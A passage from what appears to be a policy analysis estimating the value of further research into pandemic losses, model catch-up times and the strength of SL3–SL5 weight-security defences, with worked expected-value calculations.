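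A perfect study would find that *H* is only $10 billion 80% of the time. The buyer would then switch to societal defence and avert an extra $700 million. The study's value is

$$0.8 \times \$700\text{m} = \$560\text{m a year}$$

Real studies make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever value is true, there is a 72% chance that it correctly leads the buyer to switch. There is also a 2% chance that it does so when *H* is really $100 billion, which costs $11 billion:

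$$0.72 \times \$700\text{m} - 0.02 \times \$11{,}000\text{m} = \$284\text{m a year}$$

At 80% accuracy, the study's value falls to $8 million. At 70% it is worthless, because the buyer should buy security whatever the study finds. Brown and Cox likewise argue that information that can't change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

By this test, another estimate of American pandemic losses would be worth very little, since baseline harm accounts for about 1% of the variance in the comparison. Studying the share of harm that societal defences prevent would be much more useful. Researchers could fit air-cleaning equipment in randomly chosen schools or offices and count ordinary respiratory infections. This would provide some evidence for the 1–20% range, although it wouldn't reproduce an engineered epidemic.

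Catch-up time for unreleased models may be the input most worth measuring for the effort involved, because developers already hold much of the data. They could give an independent body each internal model's scores on private tests, and that body could record how long rivals and open models take to match them. It would need separate results for hacking, biology and AI research, because the lag could be long enough to justify SL5 in one area but not in another.

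To measure the fall in *q*, a developer could put a dummy weights file behind SL3 and SL4 defences and pay teams with realistic budgets to steal it. Such tests could expose a defence that fails most of the time, but they can't cheaply confirm that a defence is very strong. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Telling a 5% risk from an 11% risk would take hundreds of attempts. A realistic OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, so the tests could cost as much as a year of SL5.
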